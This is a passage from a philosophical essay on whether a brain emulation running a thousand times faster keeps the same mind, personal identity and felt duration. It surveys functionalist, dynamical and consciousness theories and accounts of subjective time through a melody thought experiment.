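We can often test the effects of a speed-up without building a fast brain. If a speed-up would make thermal noise 32 times larger relative to the signal, we can add that much noise to an emulation at k = 1 and see whether it still remembers, learns and speaks as before. We can also remove or strengthen the field coupling in the slow emulation. These tests reveal only changes in what the emulation does, so they would not satisfy someone who thinks that consciousness resides in the field itself.

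## Do theories of mind allow the same mind at a different speed?

Suppose engineers have dealt with noise, diffusion and electric fields, so that an emulation and the source of its inputs both run at k = 1,000 with every relevant ratio unchanged. In this shared speed-up, the emulation says and does what it would have at k = 1, only sooner. Whether it still has a mind, and the same one, depends on what a mind is. Few theories of mind mention speed, so we mostly have to infer how they apply here from what they imply about time.

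### When only order counts

Computational functionalism holds that the causal role that makes something a mind is a computation. The classic model of computation is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one step at a time, following fixed rules. Weiskopf (2004) explains in *The Place of Time in Cognition* that "time" in such a machine is just the order of its states, so it makes no sense to ask how long the machine spent in state 209. If having a mind means carrying out the right computation, making every step 1,000 times shorter changes nothing relevant to having a mind.

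The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn applied this to individual mental events. On his view, as Weiskopf reports it, each act of dividing 256 by 16 in one's head takes some amount of time, but dividing 256 by 16, as a type of event, has no duration. Even if every possible thinker took exactly four seconds, that would be a property of their brains or circuits.

Computational functionalism permits much more than a uniform speed-up. An operator could run one step of a digital emulation, wait a year and run the next, and the computation would be the same. A computational functionalist therefore has to accept that a pain with year-long pauses in it is the same experience as one without them. Someone who finds that incredible can still accept a mind at k = 1,000, where every part of the process speeds up by the same factor.

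Many things happen at once in a brain, so an emulation that gets their relative timing wrong will soon get their order wrong too. Speeding up or slowing down every process by the same factor preserves both the relative timing and the order.

In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen rejects the inference that, since Turing machines model computation without time, experience doesn't depend on time either. He thinks this "fetishizes" a well-known limitation of the model. Conscious experience unfolds in time, so we should presume that an account of its basis is incomplete if it leaves out time. This is a good reason not to rest the case for fast minds on Turing machines. But experience may depend on the proportions between durations rather than their length in seconds, and a fast mind keeps those proportions.

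### Thinking in real time

In 1995, Tim van Gelder and Robert Port argued that because "cognitive processes always unfold in real time", a theory has to describe how they unfold as well as which ones occur. Van Gelder and Port were dynamicists, who hold that thinking is a continuous change in interacting quantities, governed by differential equations, rather than a series of operations on symbols. Eliasmith observes in *Dynamics, Control, and Cognition* that many physical, computational and metaphysical theories ignore the role of time, often for practical reasons.

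Weiskopf finds two claims in the remark about real time, one of which is that a thinker is in a different cognitive state at practically every instant. He replies that in a fraction of a second transmitter molecules drift and muscle fibres contract imperceptibly, and that we have no reason to count every such change as a change in cognitive state. Whether a mind can be sped up doesn't depend on who is right, because if the voltage V(t) passes through a continuous range of states, so does V(kt), and each state in one has exactly one counterpart in the other. The claim would count against digital emulations at any speed, since they jump from one calculated state to the next.

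The other claim is that how long a system stays in a state, and how quickly it moves on, affect what it does. Weiskopf accepts this, but thinks a symbolic model can include assumptions about how long its basic operations take. Van Gelder and Port considered such additions futile, but Weiskopf points out that a model van Gelder admired makes the same kind of assumption. In that model, Decision Field Theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and Jim Townsend devised to explain human choices, a person compares possible consequences one pair at a time until a preference is strong enough. The parameter h is the time each comparison takes, and its value comes from fitting the model to data. If we divide h by 1,000 without changing the effect of each comparison, the model makes the same choices in a thousandth of the time.

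Piccinini (2010) points out in *The Resilience of Computationalism* that the variable t in a differential equation corresponds to real time only once someone has specified whether it counts seconds, nanoseconds or years. The steps of a Turing machine also need a time scale. *Static-Dynamic Hybridity in Dynamical Models of Cognition* adds that dynamical models involve choices about how to represent a system, and that these choices affect how the models relate to non-dynamical ones.

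Dynamicists therefore need relative timing. Whether they also need absolute timing is easier to judge from one of their favourite experiments, in which Scott Kelso had people wag their two index fingers in time with a metronome. At low rates people can move the fingers in phase or in antiphase, with each finger half a cycle behind the other. Above a certain rate, the antiphase pattern breaks down and they switch to moving in phase. Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this with an equation for the phase difference, φ:

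dφ/dt = −a · sin φ − 2b · sin 2φ

The antiphase pattern (φ = 180°) is stable only if b/a is greater than 1/4, and this ratio falls as the fingers move faster.

Absolute speed does not matter here, because a and b are both rates, measured per second, and the outcome depends only on their ratio. That ratio changes when the fingers speed up because the nerves and muscles do not speed up with them. If nerves, muscles and metronome all ran k times faster, a and b would both be k times larger, and the switch would occur at k times the old rate.

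A dynamicist could still insist that a thought's identity depends partly on how many milliseconds it takes. Weiskopf argues that if such fine timing mattered to identity, different individuals would hardly ever share a mental process. Nerve fibres keep gaining myelin up to adolescence, which speeds up some tasks, so on this view a child and an adult might be unable to have the same thought. Fevers raise a similar problem within one person. If ion channels have a Q₁₀ of 2.5, a fever of 2 °C speeds them up by about 20%, yet we assume that a feverish person can still believe what they believed the day before. These cases are evidence against tying thoughts to exact durations, but not against looser limits that k = 1,000 would exceed.

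The philosopher Andy Clark suggested a compromise, in which the timing of brain activity helps determine which representation it is. For example, a brain rhythm might serve as a kind of symbol. Weiskopf doubts that dynamicists would accept this, because the compromise treats time as a detail of how brains implement thought. In a brain running a thousand times faster, a rhythm of 40 cycles a second becomes one of 40,000. It remains the same symbol if it is identified by its relation to the brain's other rhythms, but not if it is identified by the number of cycles per clock second. The brain cannot use that number, however, because everything it could time the rhythm with has sped up too.

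### A thousandfold in 694 steps

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers argued that a silicon copy of a brain would be conscious. He imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to inputs exactly as the neurons did, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If there were no experience at the end, it must have vanished suddenly or faded. If it vanished suddenly, all of the person's experience would have depended on a single neuron. If it faded, the person would at some stage have sincerely described a bright red while experiencing only a dull pink, even though their reasoning was unimpaired. Chalmers found both possibilities implausible and concluded that experience depends on functional organization. His definition of functional organization covers a system's parts, the states they can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and inputs,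 but not how long anything takes.

Chalmers's steps change the material of a brain. Applying the argument to speed is an inference from his work, not part of it. Suppose we take an emulation that is conscious at k = 1, speed it and its surroundings up by 1%, and repeat this until k = 1,000. The number of steps is

n = ln 1,000 / ln 1.01 ≈ 694

At each step, the person makes the same reports as before, but 1% sooner. If there is no experience at k = 1,000, then either a single 1% step ended it or it faded while the person kept describing it in full.

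Another of Chalmers's arguments extends to speed. An operator could switch the emulation back and forth between k = 1 and k = 1,000, along with the music it is listening to. If the music sounded different at the higher speed, the emulation's experience would change at every switch, yet it would never notice, even if it were paying close attention.

One objection is that small steps can produce sudden changes, as when water warmed one degree at a time begins to boil. But boiling changes many other things about the water, whereas each step here changes only the absolute durations in the brain's activity and keeps every ratio the same. Any threshold would therefore have to be in absolute duration.

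The 100-millisecond minimum mentioned earlier would be such a threshold. An experience that originally takes 200 milliseconds would disappear at step 70, one that takes 300 milliseconds at step 111, and one that takes one second at step 232. Between steps 70 and 232, the person would have only their longer experiences but would still describe the missing ones. This is coherent, but it implies what Chalmers found implausible, that someone who reasons perfectly well could be badly wrong about their own experience.

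The argument depends on how strange it would be for the person to be mistaken about their experience, because the unchanged reports don't prove that the experience is unchanged. It would be very strange to feel nothing while describing agony, but less strange to say that a minute had passed when it felt much shorter, because people often misjudge durations. So the argument supports the survival of consciousness better than the survival of felt duration.

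The steps also have to be physically possible. Thermal noise, diffusion and the speed of light do not change with k, and the small mismatches this creates can add up to a large one over 694 steps. If the mismatch begins to alter the brain's activity, the reports may change too, and the argument no longer applies from that step onwards.

### The luminous room

The best-known argument about very slow thinking is the Chinese room, a thought experiment John Searle introduced in 1980. He originally intended it to show conclusively that digital computers cannot understand language or think, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but neither he nor anything else in the room seems to understand them.

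The room would be extremely slow. If one second of brain activity took 10¹⁵ operations (an illustrative figure) and the man carried out one a second, a second of thinking would take about 32 million years. According to *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990), Searle insisted that the slowness was irrelevant, because a slow thinker should still be a real thinker. Computational functionalists agree with him on this point.

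Churchland and Churchland responded with a thought experiment in which someone waves a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to James Clerk Maxwell's theory, light consists of electromagnetic waves, and the moving magnet produces such waves, but the room stays pitch-black. A critic in the 1860s might have concluded that electromagnetic waves can't be light, and dismissed the slowness of the waving as irrelevant. But the frequency is too low by a factor of about 10¹⁵, so the waves are too long, and much too weak, for human eyes to detect.

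The Churchlands agree with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. But they argue that its apparent lack of understanding doesn't prove that symbol manipulation can never amount to understanding, because nobody yet knows what understanding consists of.

The magnet's waves in the luminous room exist, even though they are too slow to be visible. In empty space, they obey the same equations as visible light and are in effect a slowed-down version of it. Churchland and Churchland write that Maxwell could correctly say the room is full of light "too feeble to appreciate". Visibility depends on how a wave's frequency compares with the frequencies an eye responds to. By analogy, an extremely slow mind might exist without our being able to recognise it, so the luminous room doesn't show that a mind can be too slow to exist. Such a mind could recognise itself as easily as before,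 since its powers of observation would have slowed down with everything else.

In "Fast Thinking" (1987), a reply to Searle, Daniel Dennett argued more directly that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to respond is not intelligent in any practical sense, however complex it is. The history of computing gives this some support. Churchland and Churchland report that signals travelled about a million times faster in the computers of the time than in brains, yet realistic simulations of object recognition took far longer than a real visual system does. They concluded that these machines had the wrong architecture for the job. The machines' slowness was therefore a sign that they did not work the way a brain does.

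Dennett's claim, though, is about how fast a mind works relative to its surroundings. A pedestrian who usually takes 0.3 seconds to react to a car would take five minutes at k = 0.001, which is far too slow for ordinary traffic but fast enough if the traffic is also 1,000 times slower. A shared speed-up leaves the relative speed unchanged, so Dennett's claim is no objection to it.

His claim is also about competence, not consciousness. The slow pedestrian who is run over may still have felt something. A mind could be useless in one world and effective in another while having the same experiences in both, unless consciousness depends on dealing with a world, as enactive theories hold.

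### What theories of consciousness imply

Scientific theories of consciousness often give times in milliseconds, and it matters whether such a figure describes human brains or is a requirement for any conscious system.

**Global workspace theory**, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed into a theory of the brain, holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it to many otherwise separate systems, such as those for memory, planning and speech. In people, this broadcast typically begins 0.2 to 0.3 seconds after a stimulus. A 2025 study by the Cogitate Consortium tested the theory by looking for bursts of activity within a set time after a picture appeared or disappeared, and mostly failed to find the burst the theory predicted after the disappearance. This is a problem for the theory as an account of human brains, but broadcasting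 does not inherently require any particular number of milliseconds. At k = 1,000, the broadcast would begin after 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds, provided that long-distance signals sped up too.

**Recurrent processing theory**, associated with Victor Lamme, holds that we consciously see something when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. Suppose an early area stays active for 100 milliseconds and the feedback takes 50 milliseconds to arrive. A uniform speed-up at k = 1,000 shortens these to 0.1 and 0.05 milliseconds, so the feedback still arrives in time. If the feedback alone still took 50 milliseconds, it would arrive long after the activity had ended, and the theory would imply that the visual processing was no longer conscious. On this theory, conscious vision therefore depends on the ratio between the two durations. Lamme has also linked recurrent processing to a particular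 type of receptor at synapses. If the receptors themselves are essential, a chip without them would not see consciously at any speed.

**Integrated information theory (IIT)**, which Giulio Tononi developed, identifies consciousness with the way a physical system's parts affect one another. A quantity called Φ measures how far the causal powers of the whole exceed those of its parts taken separately. We can describe a system in time steps of 1, 10 or 100 milliseconds, and Φ will generally differ. According to the theory, the step length that counts is the one at which Φ is highest. This preferred time grain adjusts to the system's speed. If the state of a slow system affects its state a time Δ later in a certain way, the fast system's state has the same effect after Δ/k, so

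Φ_fast(Δ) = Φ_slow(k · Δ)

If Φ peaks at 100 milliseconds in the slow system, it peaks at the same height at 0.1 milliseconds in a system 1,000 times faster. This is an inference from the theory, and it assumes that all the relevant causal relations speed up together. IIT also considers much finer descriptions, down to individual atoms. Atoms would not speed up, so one of these descriptions could in principle have a higher Φ in the fast system.

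Hardware matters more than speed in IIT. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Tononi, compared small logical networks with a simple computer that simulates them exactly. The computer behaved like the networks but had a different causal structure, so by the theory it would not have the same experience. On this view, an emulation on a conventional digital computer does not have the original's experience at any speed, even k = 1. An analog chip might, because the circuits that represent neurons physically affect one another. BrainScaleS-2 is a difficult case, since digital circuits carry its spikes and digital processors handle its slower changes. Nobody can settle the matter by calculation, because calculating Φ exactly is practical only for systems with a handful of parts.

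**Electromagnetic field theories** locate consciousness in the brain's electromagnetic field. Johnjoe McFadden has long defended one, as did Hunt and MacIver in their 2026 review. The implications depend on how engineers speed the neurons up. Raising the conductances strengthens the field, but shrinking the capacitances does not. If only the pattern of the field matters, shrinking the capacitances may preserve the mind. If consciousness needs a field of a certain frequency, neither method preserves the mind.

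In a resonance theory that Hunt developed with Jonathan Schooler, parts of a brain can form a single mind only if signals pass between them within one cycle of a shared rhythm. If signals travel at speed v and the rhythm has frequency f, the mind can be at most about v/f across. This limit stays the same if signals and rhythm speed up by the same factor. Signals can't travel faster than light, but even at 40,000 cycles a second, light travels 7.5 kilometres in one cycle, far more than the width of a brain.

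**Orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR)**, the theory of Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, is where an absolute physical scale matters most clearly. It holds that microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, can be in a combination of several states at once (a quantum superposition), and that a moment of consciousness occurs when this collapses into a single state. The time until collapse is

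t ≈ ħ/E

where E is an energy that depends on gravity and on how much the arrangements of mass in the combined states differ. A collapse after 25 milliseconds requires an E of about 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules. At k = 1,000 the collapse would have to come after 25 microseconds, which requires 1,000 times as much energy. Penrose and Hameroff estimate that a 25-millisecond collapse involves about 20 billion molecules of tubulin, the protein that microtubules are made of. The faster one would involve about 20 trillion.

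A brain contains enough tubulin for fast conscious moments, so Orch OR does not rule them out. But Penrose and Hameroff also hold that a larger E makes an experience more intense, so the fast mind would not have the same experience as the slow one. Only a universal speed-up avoids this problem. When Bergson's demon doubles every speed, ħ doubles and G quadruples, which makes E four times as large and halves the collapse time.

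Many physicists doubt that superpositions could last for milliseconds in warm tissue. In a 2025 defence of the theory, Michael Wiest cites an experiment in which rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. The result is some evidence that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, but it doesn't test the formula for the collapse time.

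| Theory | Does it contain an absolute duration? | Does the same mind survive a shared speed-up to k = 1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | No | Yes |
| Dynamical theories | No, if relative timing is enough | Yes, if relative timing is enough |
| Global workspace | No | Yes, if signal delays shrink too |
| Recurrent processing | No | Yes, if feedback speeds up too and the receptors are not essential |
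| Integrated information | No, the preferred time grain rescales | Possibly on an analog chip; a conventional digital emulation lacks it at any speed |
| Electromagnetic fields | Only if a certain frequency is required | Depends on the theory and the method of acceleration |
| Orch OR | Yes, ħ/E for a given E | No, because E would have to be 1,000 times larger |

### The same person at another speed

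A fast mind could have the right kind of experience and still not be the person who agreed to be sped up. Many philosophers think someone remains the same person over time through psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character traits in which earlier states cause later ones. Others think remaining the same person requires bodily continuity, which means keeping the same living body or at least the same brain.

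Suppose a woman's emulation has run at k = 1 for 40 years. While she is in the middle of a sentence, an operator raises k to 1,000 on the same hardware and speeds up her surroundings too. Her last slow state causes her first fast state just as it would have caused the next slow one, so she finishes the sentence and remembers how it began. The same is true if k keeps changing. Let s(t) be the total amount of brain activity completed by clock time t. Each voltage then follows V(s(t)), which passes through all the original states in the same order, so psychological continuity is unbroken. The hardware also stays the same, which is the closest an emulation comes to having the same body.

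The nearest thing to a test in living people is the slowing of the brain during some heart operations, when surgeons cool the patient to about 18 °C and stop the circulation, often for around half an hour. The electrical activity of the cortex stops during this time. Patients usually wake with their memories, and nobody doubts that they are the same people. So a person can survive a complete pause in this activity, as long as the brain's structure preserves what they have learned.

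Speeding up living tissue a thousandfold seems physically infeasible, so in practice a living person would have to replace their neurons with circuits to reach that speed. Someone who thinks survival requires bodily continuity could reasonably say that this replacement kills the person, but it would do so even if the circuits ran at the original speed (k = 1).

An uneven speed-up could break psychological continuity even if the body remained the same. If protein production lagged behind, for example, few new memories would last. The person would remember life before the speed-up but little of life after it, much like someone with severe amnesia.

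Copying raises a different problem. Suppose the woman stays at k = 1 while a copy of her runs at k = 1,000. Both are psychologically continuous with the woman before the copying, but they are two people, so they can't both be her. The one on the old hardware seems to have the better claim, even if we speed her up instead and run the copy at k = 1.

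## What fixes how long an experience feels?

Even if an emulation is still conscious at k = 1,000, how long its experiences feel could change without its reports changing. Whether it does depends on what felt duration consists in.

In *Subjective Duration* (2013), the philosopher Geoffrey Lee imagines two perceivers, Quickly and Slowly. A one-second event feels to Slowly the way a two-second event feels to Quickly, and the same holds for every other duration and rate of change they can both perceive. A ball that crosses the room in a second looks leisurely to Slowly and brisk to Quickly. Both have normally working senses and neither is mistaken, so the difference can't simply be that they disagree about how many seconds the ball takes.

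The names "Quickly" and "Slowly" describe how fast the world seems to move to each perceiver, not how fast each one thinks. Lee suggests that Slowly's timekeeping processes may run faster than Quickly's. A sped-up emulation in an ordinary room would therefore resemble Slowly.

### One melody at two speeds

Suppose a one-minute melody has 120 notes of half a second each. An emulation at k = 1,000 hears it twice, first with the recording also playing 1,000 times faster (a shared speed-up), and then at its ordinary speed (a lone speed-up). At ordinary speed, a 440 Hz tone would vibrate only once every 2.3 seconds of the emulation's brain activity, too slowly to be audible. We therefore assume that a device raises the pitch a thousandfold without shortening the notes.

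| | Ordinary listener | Emulation, accelerated melody | Emulation, ordinary melody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 1 minute | 60 ms | 1 minute |
| Brain activity | 1 minute | 1 minute | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Notes | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Brain activity per note | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
| Frames, if each takes half a second of brain activity | 120 | 120 | 120,000 |

A frame here is a short stretch of time experienced as one unit, with half a second used as an example. Accounts of felt duration differ on which of these rows, if any, matters.

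The emulation would hardly hear the ordinary melody as a melody. If its specious present covers one second of brain activity, it spans only a five-hundredth of a note. The emulation would hear each change of pitch but have to piece the tune together from memory, the way we work out that the hour hand of a clock has moved.

### Going by the clock

The simplest account is that an experience feels as long as it really lasts. In *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, Phillips (2013) defends a related claim, which he calls matching, that if we seem to perceive an event of a certain length, our experience of it lasts that long too. For example, when a singer holds a long note, it is natural to say that our experience of the note lasts as long as the note seems to.

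If clock time fixes how long an experience feels, the accelerated melody feels 60 milliseconds long to the emulation and the ordinary one feels a minute long. But after the accelerated melody, the emulation can hum all 120 notes and will say that they took about a minute. During the ordinary one, it will complain that each note lasts over eight minutes. A defender of clock time has to say that the emulation is wrong both times, by a factor of 1,000, about how long its own experience feels.

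Phillips discusses a similar problem with living people. A climber falls for one second, and the fall seems to last ten. If the climber perceived a ten-second fall, matching would require an experience that lasted ten seconds, nine of them after the climber had hit the ground. A defender of clock time could reply that the fall only seems long in memory. Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) concluded this in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?* after dropping volunteers into a net. Phillips instead keeps matching and denies that we perceive durations in seconds. He thinks we perceive how long things last relative to one another, and that judgements in seconds rely on memory.

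### A length that belongs to the experience

On what Lee calls the phenomenal metric view, an experience has a felt length, which is part of what the experience is like and may differ from its length by the clock. According to Lee, Barry Dainton defends this view or something close to it. The view is attractive in the case of pain. Suppose someone is in equally intense pain for two hours on different days, and all the processes in their brain run twice as fast during one of those hours. Intuitively, the fast hour would feel like two, and the difference would lie in the pain itself, not in what the person thought about it later.

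This view implies that the melody has a felt length each time the emulation hears it, but doesn't specify that length. If brain activity determines it, the accelerated melody feels like a minute and the ordinary one like almost 17 hours. But someone could also believe in an intrinsic felt length that depends on clock time. The view therefore has to be combined with another account before we can use it to judge how long experiences feel to fast minds.

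Lee thinks experiences have no felt length. One of his reasons is that if a single measure applied to the whole stream of consciousness, a change in it should lengthen experiences in all the senses together, but illusions that make sounds seem longer don't seem to lengthen what people see. Someone who believes in felt length could give each sense its own measure, but would then have to say how many measures there are.

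Lee's main reason concerns the structure of experience. Suppose we hear note A and then note B. On the *extensional* view, hearing them is a process that has an experience of A and an experience of B as parts, just as the performance has parts. On the *atomic* view, which he prefers, one experience presents A as earlier and B as later without containing any shorter experiences. A page of sheet music shows which note comes first, although the whole page is there at once. An atomic experience may take some time to occur and overlap with the next one.

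Felt length fits easily into the extensional view, because longer experiences are made up of shorter ones, and each shorter one can contribute to the felt length of the whole. On the atomic view, only the atoms have a character of their own. Each atom may present a note as having a certain length, but a minute of listening is a series of atoms with no further experience that spans the minute, so the minute has no felt length of its own.

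Lee's argument for atoms starts from how a brain could detect duration. Because sound reaches the ear over time, the brain has to combine earlier and later input into a signal that carries the information about duration all at once. Lee thinks that experience depends on this combined signal. An extensionalist can accept this account of the processing but deny that experience can occur only once the combined signal is ready.

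Builes and Impagnatiello argue in *Experience and Time* that our most basic experiences don't extend over time, but for a different reason: if they did, our experience would depend on the future in an implausible way. This would count against the extensional view, but apparently also against Lee's atoms, since he thinks they take time. Lee's case against an intrinsic felt length therefore depends on his particular version of atomism, which remains disputed.

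### Counting frames

In 1864, the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer proposed that experience is a succession of separate frames. He called their pace "the basic standard by which we measure time in observing nature" (quoted in Mogensen). On this view, a day would feel longer to a being that had more frames in it.

Carla Merino-Rajme has developed the idea into a quantum theory of felt duration. Her quanta are short stretches of experience that feel tightly unified, such as the "ding-dong" of a doorbell. Each quantum counts as one subjective unit of duration. During a longer event, we form a rough impression of how many quanta we have noticed, and this impression is how long the event feels.

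Merino-Rajme (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes the puzzle her theory is meant to solve. Three hours of a good party can seem to fly by, yet the guests don't seem to be talking fast. The whole feels too short although every part feels normal. On her theory, the quanta are as long as ever, but a guest who is absorbed in the party notices fewer of them. During a dull film, the viewer's attention drifts and she notices more quanta.

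The accelerated melody contains 120 quanta for the emulation, as the ordinary melody does for the ordinary listener, so it should feel just as long. The ordinary melody contains 120,000 quanta for the emulation and might feel more than 1,000 times as long, because a single note lasting eight minutes is boring and the emulation would probably notice more of its quanta.

Music is also a difficult case for theories that attribute lost time to inattention, because listening to it requires experiencing time. In *The Fragmentation of Felt Time*, Merino-Rajme argues that attentive engagement breaks felt time into fragments, and that this is why time seems to pass quickly when we listen. An absorbing melody might therefore feel shorter than a minute to the emulation, but no shorter than it would feel at k = 1.

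Mogensen doubts that we are aware of frames going by, and suggests that their number could determine felt duration whether or not we notice them. This makes it easier to compare minds that run at different speeds, but it no longer explains why having fun changes how long the party feels, since a guest who is having fun presumably has as many frames as one who isn't.

A more basic difficulty is that experience may not come in frames. The evidence from human vision is contested, and even if our experience is discrete, another mind's might be continuous. Mogensen points out that a continuous mind would have no number of frames, infinitely many, or a single one lasting from waking to falling asleep. None of these counts gives a sensible measure of how long a melody feels.

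### Thinking faster than events

Arstila and Phillips explain felt duration by comparing perceived events with the thoughts, memories and images that accompany them. On their view, time seems to slow down for a falling climber because the climber thinks an unusual amount during the fall. According to Buckley's *Slow time perception can be learned* (2014), both think the brain processes information faster in an emergency, and both reject the idea that the senses record more densely or that memory stores more.

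The best evidence for this comes from survivors of accidents, many of whom say both that the world slowed down and that their thoughts sped up. Phillips argues that this would be odd if we perceived durations absolutely, because people should then experience either a slow world with thoughts at normal speed or fast thoughts in a world at normal speed. On his account, they perceive only that a lot of thinking fits into each event. They describe this in two ways, depending on whether they take their usual pace of thought or the usual pace of the world as the standard.

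In Arstila's slightly different version, we notice our extra speed indirectly, for example by how often we can shift attention or start a new action, whereas Phillips seems to rely on direct awareness of our thoughts.

In the accelerated melody, the emulation has as many thoughts per note as an ordinary listener, so nothing seems unusual. Phillips reaches the same conclusion about Speeded-Up Earth, Christopher Peacocke's imaginary planet where everything happens twice as fast. Phillips holds that Oscar on Earth and Fast Oscar on Speeded-Up Earth would be exactly alike in their awareness of duration. Peacocke invented the planet to argue the opposite, and Chalmers has expressed sympathy with Phillips's view.

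Phillips concedes that a gradual speed-up without loss of consciousness needs more careful thought. Someone sped up by 1% at a time would remember the slower stages and might be able to compare them with the present. But if those memories also record only how much thought went with each event, the person would learn nothing from the comparison.

The ordinary melody is different because a thousand times as much thinking now accompanies each note. An emulation used to living at k = 1 would report that the music had almost stopped, or that its mind was racing, and Phillips would treat these as two descriptions of one perception. An emulation that had always run at k = 1,000 among ordinary sounds would also fit far more thought into each note than we do, but it might report nothing strange. As Mogensen notes, time should seem to pass neither fast nor slowly to a mind perceiving the world as it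 normally does.

A listener absorbed in music may hardly be thinking of anything else. Phillips replies to this sort of worry that being awake and conscious arguably requires some non-perceptual activity. But he would need to show that so little activity can still serve as a standard. Mogensen adds that Phillips's account is poorly suited to animals whose senses distinguish events much closer together in time than ours do, because it concerns what goes on alongside perception and not perception itself.

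### What there is time to do

Simon Prosser connects felt duration with action. He thinks we perceive events partly in terms of what we can do about them. According to *Explaining away temporal flow* (Lee 2017), a fast event might be one that is harder to discriminate and respond to than a slow one. A ball looks fast if we barely have time to duck. This explains why a creature would care about duration, and it doesn't require us to find a process in the head that serves as the standard.

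Prosser's examples are similar to the two versions of the melody. His twin on Slow Earth, where both brains and events are slower, has the same experiences that he has. Someone on ordinary Earth whose brain is uniformly faster sees the world in slow motion. The emulation can likewise respond to each accelerated note as we would to an ordinary one. When the melody plays at ordinary speed, the emulation has time to compose a variation before the next note arrives.

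The kind of body the emulation has might matter. If its robot arm still takes half a second to reach for a cup, the emulation could do no more with that arm during an ordinary note than we can, so nothing would seem slow if only bodily actions counted. But Lee reads Prosser as holding that organisation inside the brain determines experience, and that effects on thinking count as well as those on behaviour. On that reading, the ordinary melody seems drastically slow to the emulation.

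Prosser describes felt duration in terms of an "A-second", a subjective second that corresponds to different numbers of physical seconds in different minds. Lee objects that functional roles don't obviously come with a scale. One interval might be long enough to duck and another long enough to run away, but this doesn't make the second interval feel twice or three times as long as the first. Lee suspects that Prosser can get a scale only by appealing to the pace of some process inside the head, which Prosser hoped to avoid.

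### Density of information

Slow-motion film shows detail that we normally miss, so it is natural to think that a second feels longer if it contains more information. Tse and colleagues proposed something like this to explain why an unexpected item in a series seems to last longer than the others. Lee lists four things that "information" might mean here:

- how improbable the perceived scene was beforehand, in bits
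- how large a representation the brain needs for it
- how finely perception resolves space or time
- how many events it contains that the brain uses as cues to the passage of time.

All four imply that the accelerated melody would feel as long as the original, because the emulation receives and processes the same things, only sooner. They differ for the ordinary melody. If the brain uses notes as cues, there are still 120 of them, which suggests the melody would feel a minute long. If we measure how improbable the sound is, stretching a note adds few bits, because a note that continues is easy to predict. But if we add up all the representations the brain produces while it listens, there are about 1,000 times as many as before. So even people who agree that information density determines felt duration might disagree about how long the melody would feel to the emulation.

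Lee thinks felt duration can't be any of these measures. Hearing resolves time more finely than sight, yet time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in hearing. Time also doesn't seem to speed up when we close our eyes, which cuts off a lot of information, or when we take off our glasses.

He allows that information flow may be a cause of how long things feel, if the brain happens to use it as a clock. But a creature could take in plenty of information without having any mechanism for tracking time, and another could track time with a dedicated circuit that ignored the amount of information. The same reasoning would apply to energy use, which other researchers have proposed as the basis of felt duration.

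### A length only in retrospect

Lee rejects the idea that experiences have an intrinsic felt length and concludes that long experiences have only a retrospective one, roughly how long they seem to have lasted when we look back. Each atom of experience can present short durations, and some atoms include an impression of how long a pain or a piece of music has been going on. Quickly and Slowly differ because they tend to have different atoms in response to the same events.

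The accelerated melody would seem to the emulation to have lasted about a minute, and the ordinary one most of a day. This assumes that the processes it uses to track time have sped up with everything else.

Lee acknowledges problems with this view. Impressions can change depending on when we look back, and sometimes we form none. If an operator switched the emulation off during the last note, it could never look back on the whole melody, but it is hard to believe that the 16 hours or so it had already listened would have had no felt length. An impression also seems to need something to be about. Lee answers that it may be about how the length of the experience compares with the brain processes that track time, just as it would be for an event outside the mind.

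Five minutes of steady pain and fifteen minutes of the same pain are alike at every moment, and we can pair each moment of one with a moment of the other. Lee concludes that if clock time makes no difference to how experience feels, the two pains don't differ intrinsically in what they are like. He finds this paradoxical but accepts it, arguing that nothing we can observe in our own experience contradicts it. Whether the longer pain is worse is a further question.

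### Whose operations should we count?

It hardly matters which of these accounts is right about the accelerated melody, as long as felt duration doesn't depend on clock time. The emulation's frames, thoughts, possible responses and impressions correspond one to one with those of its slower self, so counting any of them gives the same total at both speeds. But these matching totals don't show that the melody feels equally long at both speeds if felt duration does depend on clock time.

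Comparing two minds of different designs is much harder. We might count the operations each performs, but the result depends on what we call an operation. Suppose a digital emulation calculates each neuron's voltage once for every 0.1 ms of brain activity. The accelerated melody then takes 600,000 updates per neuron. If a programmer shortens the step to 0.01 ms for greater accuracy, it takes six million, though the voltages follow nearly the same curves and the emulation reports the same tune. The extra updates are no reason to think the melody now feels ten times as long.

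The unit would therefore have to be something mental, such as a thought or a frame. But different minds may divide up their activity differently. One might recognise a melody in a single step while another compares it note by note, and there is no obvious way to decide how many of the second mind's steps equal one of the first's. Mogensen compares the problem to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

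Frames, each of which is supposed to count as one subjective unit of duration, work as a unit only among minds that have the same kind of frame. Two minds with different kinds would have no way to compare their units. It would be as if each defined the metre as the length of its own metal bar, and the two bars could never be laid side by side.

Lee could stipulate that one second for Slowly is like two for Quickly. For a real fly and human, there may be no fact about what the ratio is. An emulation and a slower run of the same emulation avoid this problem because they share all their units. If felt duration depends on their activity and not on the clock, we can therefore say exactly how their experiences compare.

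## What do experiments on people and animals show about the speed of experience?

The evidence about the speed of experience comes from living people and animals, because nobody has an emulation of a human brain to run at two speeds. Psychologists change how long an event seems to last and check what else changes with it. Biologists compare species that differ in temporal resolution, the shortest gap or change in time that a perceiver can detect. Neither method measures felt duration directly, because people report judged durations and animals can only show what they can perceive.

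### Two and a half seconds in the air

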